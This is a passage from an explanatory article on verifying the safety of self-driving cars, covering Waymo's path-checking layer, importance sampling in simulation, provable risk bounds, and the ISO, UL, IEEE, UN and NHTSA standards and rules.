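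Waymo had the school bus, flood and construction incidents although it says that a separate layer checks every path its cars plan. It described that layer in December 2025, so the layer was probably in use during at least the 2026 incidents. The layer either approved these actions or intervened too weakly. The incidents show that a separate checker can fail even in scenes where any driver would know to stop. The layer may still be useful, because recall reports don't include the paths it rejected in time.

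Such incidents are also compatible with Waymo's low crash rate, because passing a school bus illegally usually doesn't cause a crash, and the company's comparison leaves out motorways, where the construction incidents happened. Better crash reporting would help only partly. Teoh and colleagues recommend recording whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact, but that wouldn't show whether the policy, the checker or their shared perception had failed.

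### Simulating dangerous cases more often

Simulation can produce rare failures much faster than driving if engineers make dangerous situations more common and then correct for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 kilometres, and the car hits 1% of these pedestrians. The true collision rate is then one per 10 million kilometres. A simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would need 500 million kilometres to produce 50 collisions.

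Engineers can instead have a pedestrian step out in every second simulated kilometre. That is 50,000 times as often as in reality, so each collision counts as only 1/50,000 of one. In 10,000 simulated kilometres, about 5,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits 50. The estimated rate is

50 × (1/50,000) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁷ per kilometre

which is the right answer after a fifty-thousandth of the distance. In general, engineers draw situations *x* with probabilities *q*(*x*) instead of the real *p*(*x*), and weight each result by the ratio of the two:

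estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *n* is the number of simulated situations and ℓ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

The method removes much of the statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If pedestrians on real roads step out once every 20,000 kilometres, the estimate is five times too low. If they are also harder to avoid, so that the car hits 3% of them, the estimate is 15 times too low. Running more simulations would narrow the interval without correcting either error.

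Concentrating on one danger can also hide another. Suppose the car has a second fault that causes a collision once in 10 million ordinary kilometres. The simulation contains only about 5,000 ordinary kilometres, so it will almost certainly miss this fault, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the simulation does produce such a collision, that event has a weight of 2 instead of 1/50,000, and the estimate jumps to about 1,000 times the true rate. Engineers therefore need a good idea of where the dangers are before they start, and the estimate leaves out any hazard that the simulator doesn't contain.

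Still, engineers can run the same weighted cases in simulation with and without the checker, and estimate both the collisions it prevents and those it causes. A fleet record doesn't allow this comparison. The estimates still depend on how realistic the simulator is.

### Proving a limit on the overall risk

A 2025 proposal by He and colleagues for provable probabilistic safety would combine statistics of this kind with proof. Developers would prove that the overall probability of failure stays below a stated limit, and would lower that limit step by step as methods and evidence improve.

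One way to picture such a proof is to divide driving into types of situation. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all kilometres, and the developers can prove that the car fails in at most a fraction *uᵢ* of them, then

P(failure per kilometre) ≤ Σ *pᵢuᵢ* + *r*

where *r* is the share of kilometres that no proof covers, all counted as failures to be safe. A checker could make *uᵢ* very small wherever its assumptions hold. But the guaranteed limit can never be lower than *r*. Unfamiliar situations belong mostly to *r*, and estimating how common they are takes data from the road. The shares also change when the cars enter a new city.

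The proposal is a research programme and doesn't prove a limit for any car on sale. It would at least make developers state which parts of the limit come from proof, which from data and which from assumptions.

### What the standards ask for

The main standards call for developers to explain why the car is safe enough. They mostly leave the design to the developers, and none requires a separate checker.

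ISO 21448, a safety standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Developers must search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the resulting risks, and show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified. The standard is the closest match to the problem of rare dangerous actions because it explicitly includes scenarios that nobody has identified yet. It does not set a maximum crash rate for all cars.

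ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. It calls for safety requirements on the learned component, evidence that the training and test data are suitable, and monitoring after release. A developer may choose measures such as redundancy and runtime monitoring. The document is a "publicly available specification", which means it is provisional and ISO must later review it.

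UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, from 2023, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim and an independent assessment. Philip Koopman, who had earlier proposed pairing learned software with a monitor, led the drafting, but the standard doesn't prescribe that design. A developer who relies on a checker has to provide evidence that it works and is independent enough. That evidence would include a measured miss rate on the policy's own failures. Waymo says it prepares a safety case and has its process independently analysed, but readers of its crash statistics can't examine the evidence for the checker.

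IEEE 2846, published in 2022, is the standard most closely related to rule-based checkers. It lists the assumptions a safety model must include about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set their values. Those values determine whether a formula for following distance permits normal traffic.

All four are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. UN rules bind the countries that apply them. Regulation No. 157 has allowed automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft covering automated driving more generally, with a final vote planned for June. The draft would require an audited safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and incident reports after approval. Its benchmark is a competent and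 careful human driver, which is stricter than the human average used in Waymo's crash comparisons.

US federal rules contain no test of how well an automated car drives. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate and demand recalls afterwards. In January 2025, the agency proposed a voluntary programme that would include independent review of safety cases. In September 2025, it announced three changes to older standards on gear selection, windscreens and lights, to suit vehicles without a human driver. The changes would remove obstacles to building such vehicles, but wouldn't require evidence about rare dangerous actions or a checker.
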